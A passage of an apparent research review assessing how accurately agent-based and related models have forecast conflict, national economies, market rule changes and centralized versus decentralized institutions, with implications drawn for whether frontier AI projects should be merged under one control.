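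Weidmann and Idean Salehyan modeled violence and movement together in a 2013 study of Baghdad. Sunni and Shia neighborhoods had become more separate during the fighting, and observers disagreed about whether this separation or the extra American troops sent in 2007 had reduced the violence. In the model, insurgents attack members of the other group, and civilians who feel unsafe move away. Weidmann and Salehyan compared the simulated city with data on real attacks and on where each group lived, and used the fitted model to explore the effect of policing. Comparing changes in both violence and settlement tests the process more directly than comparing a single map, but the study still reconstructed past events.

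A model of Jerusalem came closest to comparing political arrangements. Ravi Bhavnani, Karsten Donnay and colleagues (2014) placed agents on a map of the city's settlement patterns and chose the settings that best fitted the observed locations of violence. They then simulated several proposed futures for the city, which differed in how far they separated Israelis and Palestinians and divided authority between them.

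In the model, arrangements that reduced contact between the groups, such as partition and separate political authorities, tended to reduce violence. The size of the reduction depended heavily on "social distance", meaning how hostile or alien the groups find each other. These results are projections of what would happen if the city adopted a given plan. Nobody has adopted any of the plans since, so the projections can't be checked. The model's fit to past violence under one arrangement only indirectly supports its projections for another, because a partition could itself change how hostile people feel.

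The Jerusalem study is a better template for studying AI control than a simulation of abstract states. It uses local data, compares named proposals and reports which assumption matters most. A similar study would need to measure something like social distance between developers or governments and estimate how a merger would change it.

### Forecasts made for governments

In 2007, the United States government agency DARPA began funding a large test of conflict forecasting, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). Its contractors forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic violence and political crises in 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific. The most successful team, from Lockheed Martin, combined agent-based models of individual countries with statistical models. The combined system met DARPA's targets on data the team had not used to fit it.

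That success does not show how much the agent-based models contributed, since a combination can do well even if one part adds little. Later published forecasts from the program relied mainly on statistical methods. ICEWS is now best known for its database of political events, which software extracted from news reports. Other forecasters have used the database to train their models.

DARPA's targets covered several measures because accuracy alone can mislead when conflict is rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 countries are about to become unstable. A forecaster who predicts stability everywhere would be 95% accurate but miss all five. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the unstable countries and 80% of the stable ones would flag four unstable countries, but also 19 stable ones, so only 4 of its 23 warnings (17%) would be right.

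Jack Goldstone and colleagues reported in 2010 that a small regression model could identify countries heading for instability two years in advance with over 80% accuracy. It used only four factors: the type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighboring countries and state discrimination against minorities. That accuracy is difficult for a complicated model to improve on. Because the regression model had no agents or interactions, it is a natural benchmark for agent-based models.

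The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the coauthor of the AGI race paper discussed earlier) has made the boldest claims for actor-based forecasts. His method starts with interviews in which experts list the people or groups involved in a decision and estimate what each one wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. A program then simulates rounds of bargaining, in which actors press each other to shift position, and reports their final positions.

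Bueno de Mesquita's often-repeated accuracy figure of about 90% comes from the CIA, which used an early version of his model. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, reported in 1995 that the forecasts were often right even when the experts who had supplied the inputs were wrong. This evidence comes from forecasts made in advance, and it is more favorable than any for models with simulated maps. But outsiders could not examine a full list of the forecasts, decide what counted as correct, or compare the results with those of a simple alternative.

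A public comparison produced less favorable results. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues collected experts' estimates of governments' positions on 162 disputed issues in European lawmaking, then tested many models against the actual decisions. A simple average of the positions, weighted by influence and interest, did about as well as or better than the elaborate bargaining models, including one based on Bueno de Mesquita's approach. Much of the models' value may therefore come from asking experts structured questions, and the simulated bargaining may add little.

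Conflict forecasters now have regular public tests. Researchers at Uppsala University started ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. In 2020, ViEWS organized a competition in which teams predicted changes in the number of deaths in African conflicts from October 2020 to March 2021, submitting their predictions before the period began. The entries were mainly machine-learning and statistical models, such as neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Combining several models worked better than using a typical single model. Most entries used similar methods in a second competition, launched in 2023, in which teams estimated the probability of every possible death toll.

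Fighting tends to continue where it is already under way, so recent violence is one of the best predictors of violence next month. Methods that learn this pattern from thousands of past cases have an advantage over agent-based models. Agent-based modelers usually have to specify motives and beliefs that nobody can observe, and errors in those can outweigh any gain from realism. Some modelers don't attempt this kind of forecast. *Modelling the Trump effect*, published in The Strategist, says that its simulations of competing states show general classes of behavior, not precise behavior.

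Statistical forecasts of conflict work because next month usually resembles last month. That would no longer hold after a merger of all AI projects, so the forecasts' success does not make them suitable for choosing who should control AI. Agent-based models can represent such a change, but they have not been shown to be as reliable.

### The number of armed powers and peace

This record does not support a general rule that having fewer armed powers is safer, or that having more is. In Chupilkin's game with language models, adding a third player made war more common, but the players could not form alliances. The collective security simulation suggests that a system of many powers can last longer if they respond jointly to aggression.

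Even the effect of easier attack is uncertain. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts toward offense, they become worse off at first, but beyond some point their welfare rises again. Modelers who test only part of this range could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether making attack easier is good. The model has only two states, so it can't show how adding a third would change the point at which welfare starts to rise.

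Historical data on states are as one-sided as the data on AI companies. They cover many systems of rival states and some regional empires, but no government has ever ruled the whole world.

A comparison between one power and several also has to include the transition between them. In *Trilateral politics in hierarchy war and state formation*, simulated political units were at least 2.5 times as likely to unite because of war as to unite for economic gain. In Cederman's model, conquest left only six states, and looking only at those six would miss the wars that removed the other 60. Governments could create a single AI project by agreement rather than war. But if some of them refused to join, a model that started with the project already in place would leave out the transition, the most dangerous part of the plan.

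## Have agent-based models predicted markets and economies?

Agent-based models can now forecast national economies about as accurately as the standard models that central banks use, but simple statistical methods often do just as well. Modelers have published a few forecasts before the outcome was known. Two predictions of the damage from COVID-19 lockdowns were roughly right, but a well-known prediction about the effect of a new stock-market rule was in the wrong direction.

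Economies offer better tests than wars because governments publish new figures every quarter, so modelers can check the same model's forecasts dozens of times. Governments and exchanges also change their rules fairly often, and a modeler who simulates a change in advance is comparing an existing arrangement with an untried one. Anyone choosing between one AI project and several would have to make the same kind of comparison.

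### A simulated agent for every Austrian

The best-documented case is a model of Austria. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates each of the country's 8.8 million inhabitants and more than half a million businesses as a separate agent.

The firms belong to 62 industries. At the start of each quarter, a firm plans to produce enough to meet last quarter's demand for its product plus the growth it expects in the whole economy. It needs workers, machinery and materials in fixed proportions, so whichever is scarcest limits its output. Households spend a fixed share of their expected income, about 94% in the 2010 version. Buyers choose sellers at random, but are more likely to choose large firms and firms with low prices. A bank lends to firms, the government collects taxes and pays benefits, and a central bank sets interest rates.

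All the agents predict growth with the same simple formula:

log(next quarter's output) = α × log(this quarter's output) + β

They re-estimate α and β every quarter as new figures arrive. They learn the version of this formula that best fits their economy, even though they don't understand how the economy works.

Poledna and colleagues had few parameters to adjust because they took most values directly from official data, such as the census, tax receipts, and tables of what each industry buys from the others. They estimated separate statistical trends for exports, imports, and government spending, which the agents do not control.

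They then set the model to match Austria in each of 39 quarters, from early 2010 to late 2019. From each starting point, they ran 500 simulations of up to three years and averaged the results. The table compares the model's errors in forecasting gross domestic product (GDP) with those of four other methods. The errors are approximate percentages of GDP, with large misses weighted more heavily than small ones.

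| Method | Basis of the forecast | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | Last quarter's values of eight economic variables | 0.45 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Simple autoregression | Last quarter's GDP growth alone | 0.52 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Standard central-bank model | Households and firms that plan ahead optimally | 0.51 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Agent-based model | Simulated people and firms | 0.51 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
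| Error-correction model | Eight variables, some of which stay close together in the long run | 0.40 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Three years ahead, the agent-based model's error was 49% lower than that of the vector autoregression. But the vector autoregression was a weak benchmark. It had 72 coefficients, estimated at first from only 53 quarters of data, and models with so many coefficients and so little data tend to forecast badly. The formula that used only last quarter's growth did about as well as the agent-based model. The error-correction model, which is also purely statistical, had an error 65% lower than that of the vector autoregression.

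The 49% advantage was not statistically significant either (p = 0.50). If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. Only 28 of the 39 starting points left room for a three-year forecast before the data ended, and these forecasts overlapped heavily. The whole period contains only about three non-overlapping three-year stretches, so an error about one slow recovery would make many forecasts in a row wrong.

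*Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), an earlier version of the study, said that the model could "in the long run significantly outperform" standard methods. The 2023 version says only that the model can compete with them.

The forecasts were out-of-sample but not real-time. Poledna and colleagues used the final, revised statistics, including industry tables that take Austria four to five years to produce. A forecaster working in 2010 would have had older and less accurate figures. The researchers acknowledge this and leave a real-time test for later research.

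The model's accuracy also varied by industry. In construction, it beat a vector autoregression at every horizon, by 8% to 24%. In real estate, its three-year error was almost four times the vector autoregression's. Poledna and colleagues had expected the model to do poorly in industries driven by forces outside it, and official real-estate figures depend partly on how statisticians estimate rents.

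Outside forces also mattered in forecasts of the whole economy. When Poledna and colleagues gave their model the actual future values of exports, imports and government spending, its three-year error for GDP fell from about 3.0% to 1.3%. More than half of the original error therefore came from these inputs, which the model took as given. A simple autoregression with the same information did nearly as well, with an error of 1.4%.

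### Accuracy that does not depend on the agents

The Austrian model's millions of agents may have contributed little to its forecasts. *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) rebuilt the model and varied the number of agents. Accuracy hardly changed, even when each agent stood for 100,000 real ones, which would reduce 8.8 million Austrians to 88 agents. At that smallest scale, the error for GDP three years ahead was 4.9% larger than that of a simple autoregression. At full scale it was 2.9% larger, and neither difference from the autoregression was statistically significant.

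Di Domenico and colleagues attribute this to how similar the agents are. All agents expect the same growth and inflation, all firms in an industry use the same production recipe, and all households divide their spending in the same way. Buyers can also keep searching until they find a seller with stock. With so little variety, a simulation with a hundred agents behaves much like one with a million. They conclude that the model works mainly as a statistical model of the whole economy, and that the detailed data add only a little.

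Changing the agents' behavior also made little difference to the forecasts' overall accuracy. In one test, firms planned to produce exactly what customers had ordered last quarter. In others, they assumed that recent changes in demand would continue. We therefore can't tell from the forecasts' accuracy which of these rules real firms follow, which is another example of under-determination.

The Austrian model therefore passes a hard test of accuracy, but the result doesn't show that interactions between its agents improve the forecast. Its record is weak evidence that a similar model could predict how one AI lab reacts when another pulls ahead.

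Di Domenico and colleagues also applied the model to Italy, which had a much rougher decade. Its error for GDP one quarter ahead was 33% to 39% larger than that of a simple autoregression, depending on the scale. Its three-year error was 14% to 18% smaller, but the difference was not significant at any scale. The model forecast Italian government spending well, but it missed the debt crisis of 2011 to 2013 because its forecasts quickly settled toward the same average path whether they began in a boom or a slump.

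A 50-year simulation showed one reason the model would handle financial crises poorly. Unpaid loans piled up until the bank owed more than it owned, yet the economy kept growing. Firms that could not get a loan kept operating with a negative bank balance. In a real credit crunch, many of them would have had to cut production or close.

### Crises and other countries

*Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026) presents a model of the euro area that can generate crises by itself. According to results the two economists circulated before publication, each simulated firm or person represents a thousand real ones, and firms can borrow only up to a fixed share of the expected value of their buildings and equipment. If those values fall, firms can borrow less, so they invest less, which weakens the economy and lowers the values further.

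Using data up to the end of 2006, the model forecast a recession in the following three years, while a simple autoregression and a standard central-bank model did not. The simulated recession was milder than the real one because the model assumed that exports would keep growing. When Hommes and Poledna entered the actual collapse in exports, simulated GDP came very close to actual GDP. When they removed the borrowing limits, the model no longer produced a recession.

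This is the best evidence so far that interactions between agents can improve an economic forecast, but the model was designed with hindsight. Its data stopped in 2006, but economists spent the years after 2008 working out how falling asset values and tight credit had deepened the recession. Hommes and Poledna could decide to include that mechanism because they knew what had happened. Someone building a model in 2006 would have had to choose it from many possible sources of trouble.

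The model also predicted the general course of the crisis better than its timing. In forecasts that started in 2007 and 2008, its GDP error was 32% larger than a simple autoregression's one quarter ahead, but 54% smaller three years ahead. The standard model, which had no financial sector, did nearly as well at three years, with an error 50% smaller than the autoregression's.

Anyone using such a model to warn of crises would also need to know how often it forecasts a crisis that never comes. One success from 2006 is not enough to estimate this rate. The euro area had few crises to test the model on, so a larger set of countries helps.

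*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) extends the Austrian model and tests it on all 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It adds a housing market, more realistic lending, and households that differ in age, income and wealth. It also uses a statistical method to fit some parameters to each country's past, instead of taking them all from official tables.

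The new model had lower errors than both the Austrian design and a simple autoregression on all five measures of the economy in 33 of the 38 countries. Wiese and colleagues also compared how probable the observed data were under the two agent-based models, for every country and starting date. The data were more probable under the new model in 65% of these comparisons and under the Austrian design in about a third.

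Testing on 38 countries makes a lucky result much less likely, but national economies tend to rise and fall together, so this amounts to fewer than 38 independent tests. The simple autoregression is also an easier benchmark than an error-correction model, which easily outperformed it in Austria. Most of the parameters that mattered in the new model concern how much firms decide to produce, so measuring a few key decisions better may have helped more than adding detail about people.

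Central banks have shown interest in agent-based models but have not adopted them as their main forecasting tools. Researchers at the Bank of Canada extended the Austrian design into a model of Canada called CANVAS, and reported that its forecasts were competitive with those of standard models. In 2016, Bank of England researchers published an agent-based model of the British housing market. In their simulations, limiting the share of mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income damped the cycle of rising and falling prices. Later prices cannot directly confirm this result, because the Bank had already introduced such a limit in 2014 and nobody can observe the same market without it.

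### Forecasts published before the outcome

In April 2020, members of the Austrian team used their model to estimate what the country's first COVID-19 lockdown would do to the economy. They entered the pandemic's shock themselves rather than using the model to predict it, drawing on March unemployment figures for each industry and another organization's scenario for trade. They assumed that about 65% of companies would use a government program that paid employers to keep their staff.

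The result was a conditional projection, a statement of what will happen if a specified policy or event occurs. The team projected that GDP would fall by slightly more than 6% in 2020 if the lockdown lasted until mid-May. GDP fell by 6.6%, but Austria locked down again in November and December, so the condition did not hold. The projection was still nearly right, which suggests that some errors canceled out. The team also projected growth of over 2.5% for 2021, in line with Austria's main forecasting institutes at the time, but the economy grew by more than 4%.

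A British forecast was even closer. In May 2020, Anton Pichler, Doyne Farmer and colleagues projected that Britain's GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. Official statisticians first put the fall at 22.1%. The median forecast from a group of institutions and financial firms was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England's scenario was a fall of close to 30%.

Pichler and colleagues forecast well partly because they distinguished the inputs each industry needs from those it can temporarily do without. Many economic models assume either that firms can easily replace a missing input or that production stops without it. A steelmaker cannot make steel without iron, but it can operate for two months without restaurants or management consultants. The team asked industry analysts to rate which inputs were essential, then simulated how closures would spread through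 suppliers and customers as stocks ran down. The forecast depended heavily on these ratings.

Whether this model counts as agent-based is debatable. Wiese and colleagues list it among agent-based models that have forecast well, but Pichler and colleagues call it a dynamic input-output model. It treats each industry as a single producer and all households as one group. Like the agents in an agent-based model, its industries follow rules, affect each other and can fail to find what they need. But the model has no large population of different decision-makers, so its success is weak evidence on whether simulating one would help.

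Luck may also have helped, since many groups published forecasts and one of them was likely to come close. The British team had good reasons for its number, but one accurate forecast should count for less than a record of many. The forecast also appeared after more than half of the quarter had passed, when the lockdown rules were known.

### Nasdaq's switch to pennies

The closest match to a choice between two arrangements is a simulation of the Nasdaq stock exchange. Until 2001, Nasdaq quoted most share prices in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents). American regulators required exchanges to switch to decimal prices, with steps of one cent. Before the switch, Nasdaq hired the company BiosGroup to simulate it, and Vincent Darley and Alexander Outkin helped build the model.

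Its agents were investors and the dealers who post prices at which they will buy and sell. Some dealers behaved like parasites, waiting for someone else to post a good price and then offering a slightly better one. If a dealer offers to buy at $20, a rival has to bid at least $20.0625 to beat that price when prices move in sixteenths of a dollar, but only $20.01 when they move in pennies. Dealers who expect rivals to beat their prices by only a penny have less reason to post good ones.

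In the simulations, smaller price steps could therefore make it harder for the market to find a share's proper price. They could even widen the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. This was surprising because smaller steps make a narrower spread possible.

Nasdaq completed the switch to finer price increments in April 2001, and spreads fell sharply. The economist Hendrik Bessembinder compared trading before and after the change and found that spreads fell most for heavily traded shares. He found no sign that the change had damaged dealers' willingness to trade in the way the simulations suggested. Dealers did offer fewer shares at the best price after the switch, so the parasitic trading was real, but its effect was too weak to outweigh the benefit of finer prices. Darley and Outkin judged the model's overall record favorably in a 2007 book, though they were assessing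 their own work.

The model captured a real mechanism but predicted the wrong net effect on spreads. This kind of error is serious for anyone choosing between arrangements, because the choice depends on the net effect. A simulation of AI control could just as easily correctly predict that a single project would attract more spies but be wrong about whether it would lose more secrets.

### A tax that calms markets or unsettles them

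Agent-based modelers have also disagreed about the direction of an effect. In the 1970s, the economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on currency trades to discourage short-term speculation. Supporters of similar taxes on shares expect them to make prices steadier. Simulations have supported both sides:

- Frank Westerhoff and Roberto Dieci (2006) modeled speculators who can move between two markets. A tax in one market steadied prices there but unsettled the other, while a tax in both steadied both.
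- Katiuscia Mannaro, Michele Marchesi and Alessio Setzu (2008) simulated four types of trader with limited money. The tax reduced trading and made prices more volatile.
- Paolo Pellizzari and Westerhoff (2009) found that the answer depends on how the market works. A tax could steady prices where specialist dealers always stand ready to trade, but probably not where buyers and sellers have to find each other's orders.

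The third result helps explain the other two. A tax drives away some speculators, which reduces the number of speculative orders. It also leaves fewer people to trade with, so each remaining order moves the price further. Suppose, as a simplification, that the size of price swings is proportional to the number of speculative orders multiplied by the effect of each one. If the tax removes 20% of the orders and raises the effect of each by 10%, swings become 12% smaller (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). If it raises the effect of each by 30%, swings become 4% larger (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

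France provided a real-world test in 2012 when it taxed purchases of shares in its large companies. Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Olena Havrylchyk compared these shares with similar untaxed ones on the same exchange. Trading in the taxed shares fell, but they found no significant effect on volatility. At the French rate, the two forces may have roughly canceled out, or both may have been small. The earlier simulations could not have supplied this evidence.

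Merging AI projects involves a similar trade-off, because it could make failures rarer but each one more damaging. Two careful modelers could agree about both effects but disagree about their size, and so rank merged and separate projects differently.

### When economic forecasts worked

The successful forecasts started from detailed measurements of what each industry bought, sold and employed, which the Austrian and British teams could look up. National accounts must also balance, because every euro one person spends is received by someone else. This keeps a simulated economy fairly close to the real one even when the rules for behavior are crude. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, because two developers cannot use the same chip at the same moment, but nothing similar limits how much they distrust each other or how much risk they take.

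None of the forecasts extended more than three years ahead, while a decision about who controls AI could matter for decades. The Austrian model's error grew about sixfold over those three years. The agent-based models tended to perform best relative to simpler methods at two or three years, but the evidence is weakest there because the forecasts overlap.

The Austrian model's forecasts could be scored repeatedly, by restarting the model in dozens of quarters and applying it to another country. This let outside researchers discover that the number of agents made no difference and that the model performed badly in a volatile economy. The Nasdaq model had only one rule change to predict, and a merger of all frontier AI projects would probably also happen only once.

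Stable institutions helped too. Austria kept broadly the same banks, taxes and industries throughout the 2010s, and the modelers could hold banking rules constant. Even during the lockdowns, which had no precedent in living memory, the links between suppliers and customers stayed much as they were. Governments announced which businesses had to close, so modelers could enter the shock almost directly and calculate how it would spread.

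The Nasdaq switch and the transaction tax were smaller changes, but modelers had more trouble with them because the outcomes depended on how traders would change their strategies. Centralizing AI would present the same difficulty, because its effects would depend on how the merged project's leaders, its staff and rival governments behaved once it existed.

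## What have models of centralized and decentralized institutions got right?

Researchers have simulated centralized and decentralized governments, firms and scientific communities for more than 20 years. They have been more successful at finding mechanisms than at ranking types of organization, and no type has proved better in general. Experiments with people support one of their main ideas, that a group can settle too early on a mediocre solution if news of it spreads too fast. The strongest evidence comes from studies of shared resources, such as irrigation water, which combined models with laboratory experiments and fieldwork.

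### Searching a landscape

Most of these models represent a problem as a landscape. Every point is a possible solution, such as a set of welfare rules or a product design, and its height represents how well that solution works. Agents can't see the whole landscape. They typically change one feature at a time and keep the change if it helps, so they climb until no single change would take them higher. That point may be a local peak, far below the best solution.

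A common version is the NK landscape, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. A solution consists of *N* yes-or-no choices. The amount each choice adds to the solution's value depends on that choice and on *K* of the others. If *K* is 0, the choices do not interact and there is only one peak, which any agent that keeps making improvements will reach. If *K* is *N* − 1, every choice affects all the others, and the expected number of local peaks is 2ᴺ/(*N* + 1). With 20 choices, that is almost 50,000 peaks among about a million solutions.

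### Governments that experiment in parallel

*Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 2000) modeled federated organizations, in which subunits such as states search for good policies in parallel. The organization can then use or combine the best policies they find. The benefit of this approach first rose and then fell as the problem got harder.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose that ten states search independently for the best policy, each finds it with probability *q*, and the rest copy any state that succeeds. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰. The formula for the risk of at least one accident among several AI projects has the same form.

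| Chance that one search succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50 |
| 20% | 89% | 69 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |

Parallel search helps most on moderately hard problems, because one government can solve an easy problem alone and ten will probably all fail at a very hard one. The governments also have to search differently, because if all ten start with the same policy and try the same changes, they will find no more than one would.

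If each of ten AI projects independently had a 20% chance of discovering a reliable safety method and a 5% chance of causing an irreversible accident, there would be an 89% chance of at least one discovery and a 40% chance of at least one accident. Search models usually include only the discoveries, because an agent that tries a bad solution can go back to its old one.

### Firms that decentralize for a while

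In *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003) simulated firms with three structures. A centralized firm makes every decision for the firm as a whole. A decentralized firm has two divisions that decide independently. A temporarily decentralized firm starts with independent divisions and later reunites them.

If neither division's decisions affect the other, each can do what is best for itself without hurting the firm. But in Siggelkow and Levinthal's model, neither permanent centralization nor permanent decentralization performed well when the divisions' decisions affected each other pervasively. Firms that decentralized temporarily did best in the long run.

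A made-up example shows how this can happen. A design division chooses between an old and a new design, and a sales division chooses between its current plan, discounts and premium prices. Only one division can change its choice at a time.

| Design | Sales plan | Design division's profit | Sales division's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Current | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Old | Discounts | 3 | 4 | 7 |
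| Old | Premium | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| New | Current | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| New | Discounts | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| New | Premium | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The firm starts with the old design and the current sales plan. A head office would stay there, because any single change lowers the firm's profit. An independent design division would switch to the new design to raise its own profit from 5 to 6. The sales division would respond with discounts. Neither division would then want to change again, and the firm would earn 9. If the head office then took over, it would switch to premium prices and raise the firm's profit to 14. The sales division would not make this switch itself, because its own profit would fall from 5 to 4.

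A government could try a similar sequence with AI by letting companies compete now and merging their projects later. But the head office in the model can always take back control, while a government might not be able to if the companies had become powerful by then. A society also might not survive the AI equivalent of the period of lower profits that the firm survives.

### When slower communication helps

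Researchers have tested a related question with people, which is whether a group solves problems better when news of good solutions spreads quickly. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this question in 2007 with 100 agents on an NK landscape. Each agent copied a neighbor with a better solution, or tried one random change if no neighbor had one. Groups did better at first in "efficient" networks, where information passes between agents in few steps. In the long run, groups with slower networks did better, because their members did not all copy the same early success and stop exploring.

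No agent in either kind of network has authority over the others, so both are distributed. For AI, the comparison is more relevant to whether rival developers should share their methods than to how many developers there should be.

*Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) found that people do tend to converge. Participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbors' scores, and group members settled on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed. But *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), which reports 256 web-based experiments, contradicted Lazer and Friedman's main result. Groups of 16 people spent 15 rounds looking for high payoffs on a map, and those in networks could see the choices and earnings of three others. Groups with faster networks earned more, even though the map had several peaks, which should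 have favored slower networks.

This evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests, because Mason and Watts used only eight networks. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalyzed 232 of the games. The average distance between players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps, and average earnings fell by 4.65 points with each extra step. The p-value was 0.010 when the paper treated every game as a separate observation. When it averaged the games on each network, leaving eight observations, the p-value rose to 0.082, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

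Later simulations suggest that the two results differ because of how agents learn from each other. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 agents on landscapes with 15 choices. Each agent looked at three others and switched to one of their solutions only if it was better than its own. Slower networks did better when agents considered the solution of the most successful of the three, while faster networks did better when agents considered the most common solution.

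Mason and Watts's participants were especially likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbors shared, so they may have behaved more like agents that copy the most common solution. Barkoczi and Galesic could not establish exactly what rules the participants followed. In their own simulations, copying the most common solution worked better in every network than copying the most successful agent, so changing how agents learn might help more than changing how they are connected.

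The effect of how agents are connected also depends on how difficult the problem is. In *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014) ran a version of Lazer and Friedman's model with every value of *K* from 0 to 19, using 100 landscapes per value and 100 runs per landscape. They compared agents arranged in a line with agents who were all connected. The line was more likely to find the best solution to moderately difficult problems, but its advantage shrank toward zero for very easy and very hard ones. They found a similar pattern when agents searched for the shortest route between up to 20 cities.

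Herrmann and colleagues suggest that Mason and Watts's map may have been too easy or too hard for the network to affect how often groups found the best point. That could explain why this measure did not differ significantly between networks, but not why groups in faster networks earned more.

### A test with data scientists

The best support for Lazer and Friedman's prediction comes from *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), an experiment with 180 data scientists. In each of eight trials, two groups chose which variables to include in a statistical model. One problem offered 14 variables, which allowed 16,384 possible combinations. Both groups started with the same solutions. Members of one group saw the work of four neighbors, while members of the other were connected to everyone and saw the four best solutions in the group.

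After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the groups with the slower network. By the end, the groups with the slower network had found the better solution in all eight trials, by an average of 20%. If the network made no difference, one type of group would do better in all eight trials less than 1% of the time. The groups with the slower network found the best possible solution in four trials, and the fully connected groups never did. Members of both types of group explored equally often, but those in the slower network were spread over more of the landscape, so they found 36% more solutions.

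However, the software made people search much as Lazer and Friedman's agents do. Participants could add or remove variables step by step, and if a change made their solution worse, the program restored the old one. The experiment is good evidence that slower networks help people who search this way, but it doesn't show how often people would choose to.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, argue that people in groups do more than copy each other. Each of their 16 simulated agents has a skill that lets it see certain solutions a few steps away. An agent can copy its best neighbor or collaborate by asking its neighbors what they would try in its position. Networks that spread information more slowly did better when agents mostly copied, while fully connected networks did better when agents mostly collaborated.

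The comparison also depended on how success was measured. On complex landscapes, the best solution found by agents that only copied was worse than the best found by agents working alone, but copying raised the average agent's result. Both measures matter for AI safety, because one developer's discovery offers little protection if careless developers don't adopt it. Akçakır and colleagues found that a well-connected group could do well on both measures by collaborating first and copying later.

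### A center that listens

In *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019) compared seven networks. In four of them, unlike in any of the networks above, communication flowed mainly through a few central people. The researchers had 1,620 people try to solve fictional murders in 15-minute trials. Early clues pointed to the wrong suspect, and clues to the right one only became available later.

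Centralization helped groups change their minds. People at the edges had little direct influence on each other, so they were less likely to get stuck on the first suspect. The people at the center could then notice a promising new idea and spread it. But centralization helped only if the people at the center also learned from those at the edges, which doesn't happen in many top-down organizations.

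The same network can also help with one part of a problem and hurt another. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) found that densely clustered groups gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. An AI project's leaders might therefore want staff to pool test results but interpret them separately.

In the murder experiment, central people passed on information but couldn't order anyone to name a particular suspect. The leaders of a single AI project could overrule their staff, and might ignore or punish those who brought bad news.

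### Scientists who share less

In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that scientists can be more reliable as a group if they know less about each other's results. In Zollman's model, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist tests whichever treatment seems better, learns from their own results and their neighbors' results, and chooses again.

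In Zollman's model, sparsely connected communities of scientists took longer to agree than fully connected ones but reached the right answer more often. A scientist who decides that a new treatment is worse than the old one stops testing it. If everyone is connected, a run of unlucky results can persuade the whole community to give up on the new treatment even when it is better, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, someone is more likely to keep testing it.

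*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) varied the number of scientists, the number of tests per round and how much better one treatment was than the other. Sparse communication helped only in a small part of the range tested, where the better treatment was especially hard to identify.

Suppose the old treatment works 50% of the time, and a scientist gives the new one to 1,000 patients. If the new one works 50.1% of the time, it will cure 501 patients on average, but chance typically moves the result by about 16 in either direction, so nearly half the time it will cure fewer than 500 and look worse than the old treatment. If it works 55% of the time, it will cure fewer than 500 in less than one trial in a thousand. Misleading results are then so rare that sharing them widely does little harm.

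Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". Scientists can usually settle easy questions however they communicate, but Zollman's result could still matter for AI safety, where some questions may be very hard. For example, if a training method made dangerous behavior only slightly rarer, a few unlucky experiments could lead every developer to drop it. But developers would need to know beforehand that a question was this hard, and waiting longer for an answer could itself be dangerous.

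Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja later changed other assumptions in Zollman's model, including how scientists interact and judge competing theories, and found that the effect of communication depended strongly on the conditions. Zollman's result can occur, but their findings removed the basis for treating it as a general rule.

### Shared resources

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, documented communities that had made and enforced their own rules for generations to manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. She also documented communities that had failed. Many scholars had assumed that users would exhaust such a resource unless a government controlled it or split it into private property.

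Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner then studied the problem in laboratory experiments published in 1992. Groups of eight people repeatedly decided how much to invest in a shared resource that paid less as total use increased. In the version where players had the most to invest, groups that could not communicate earned about a fifth of the possible gains. Groups that could talk regularly earned almost three-quarters, although their promises were not binding. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned about 90%, even after subtracting the cost of the fines. When people could fine each other but not talk, the cost of the fines left them worse off than groups with neither option.

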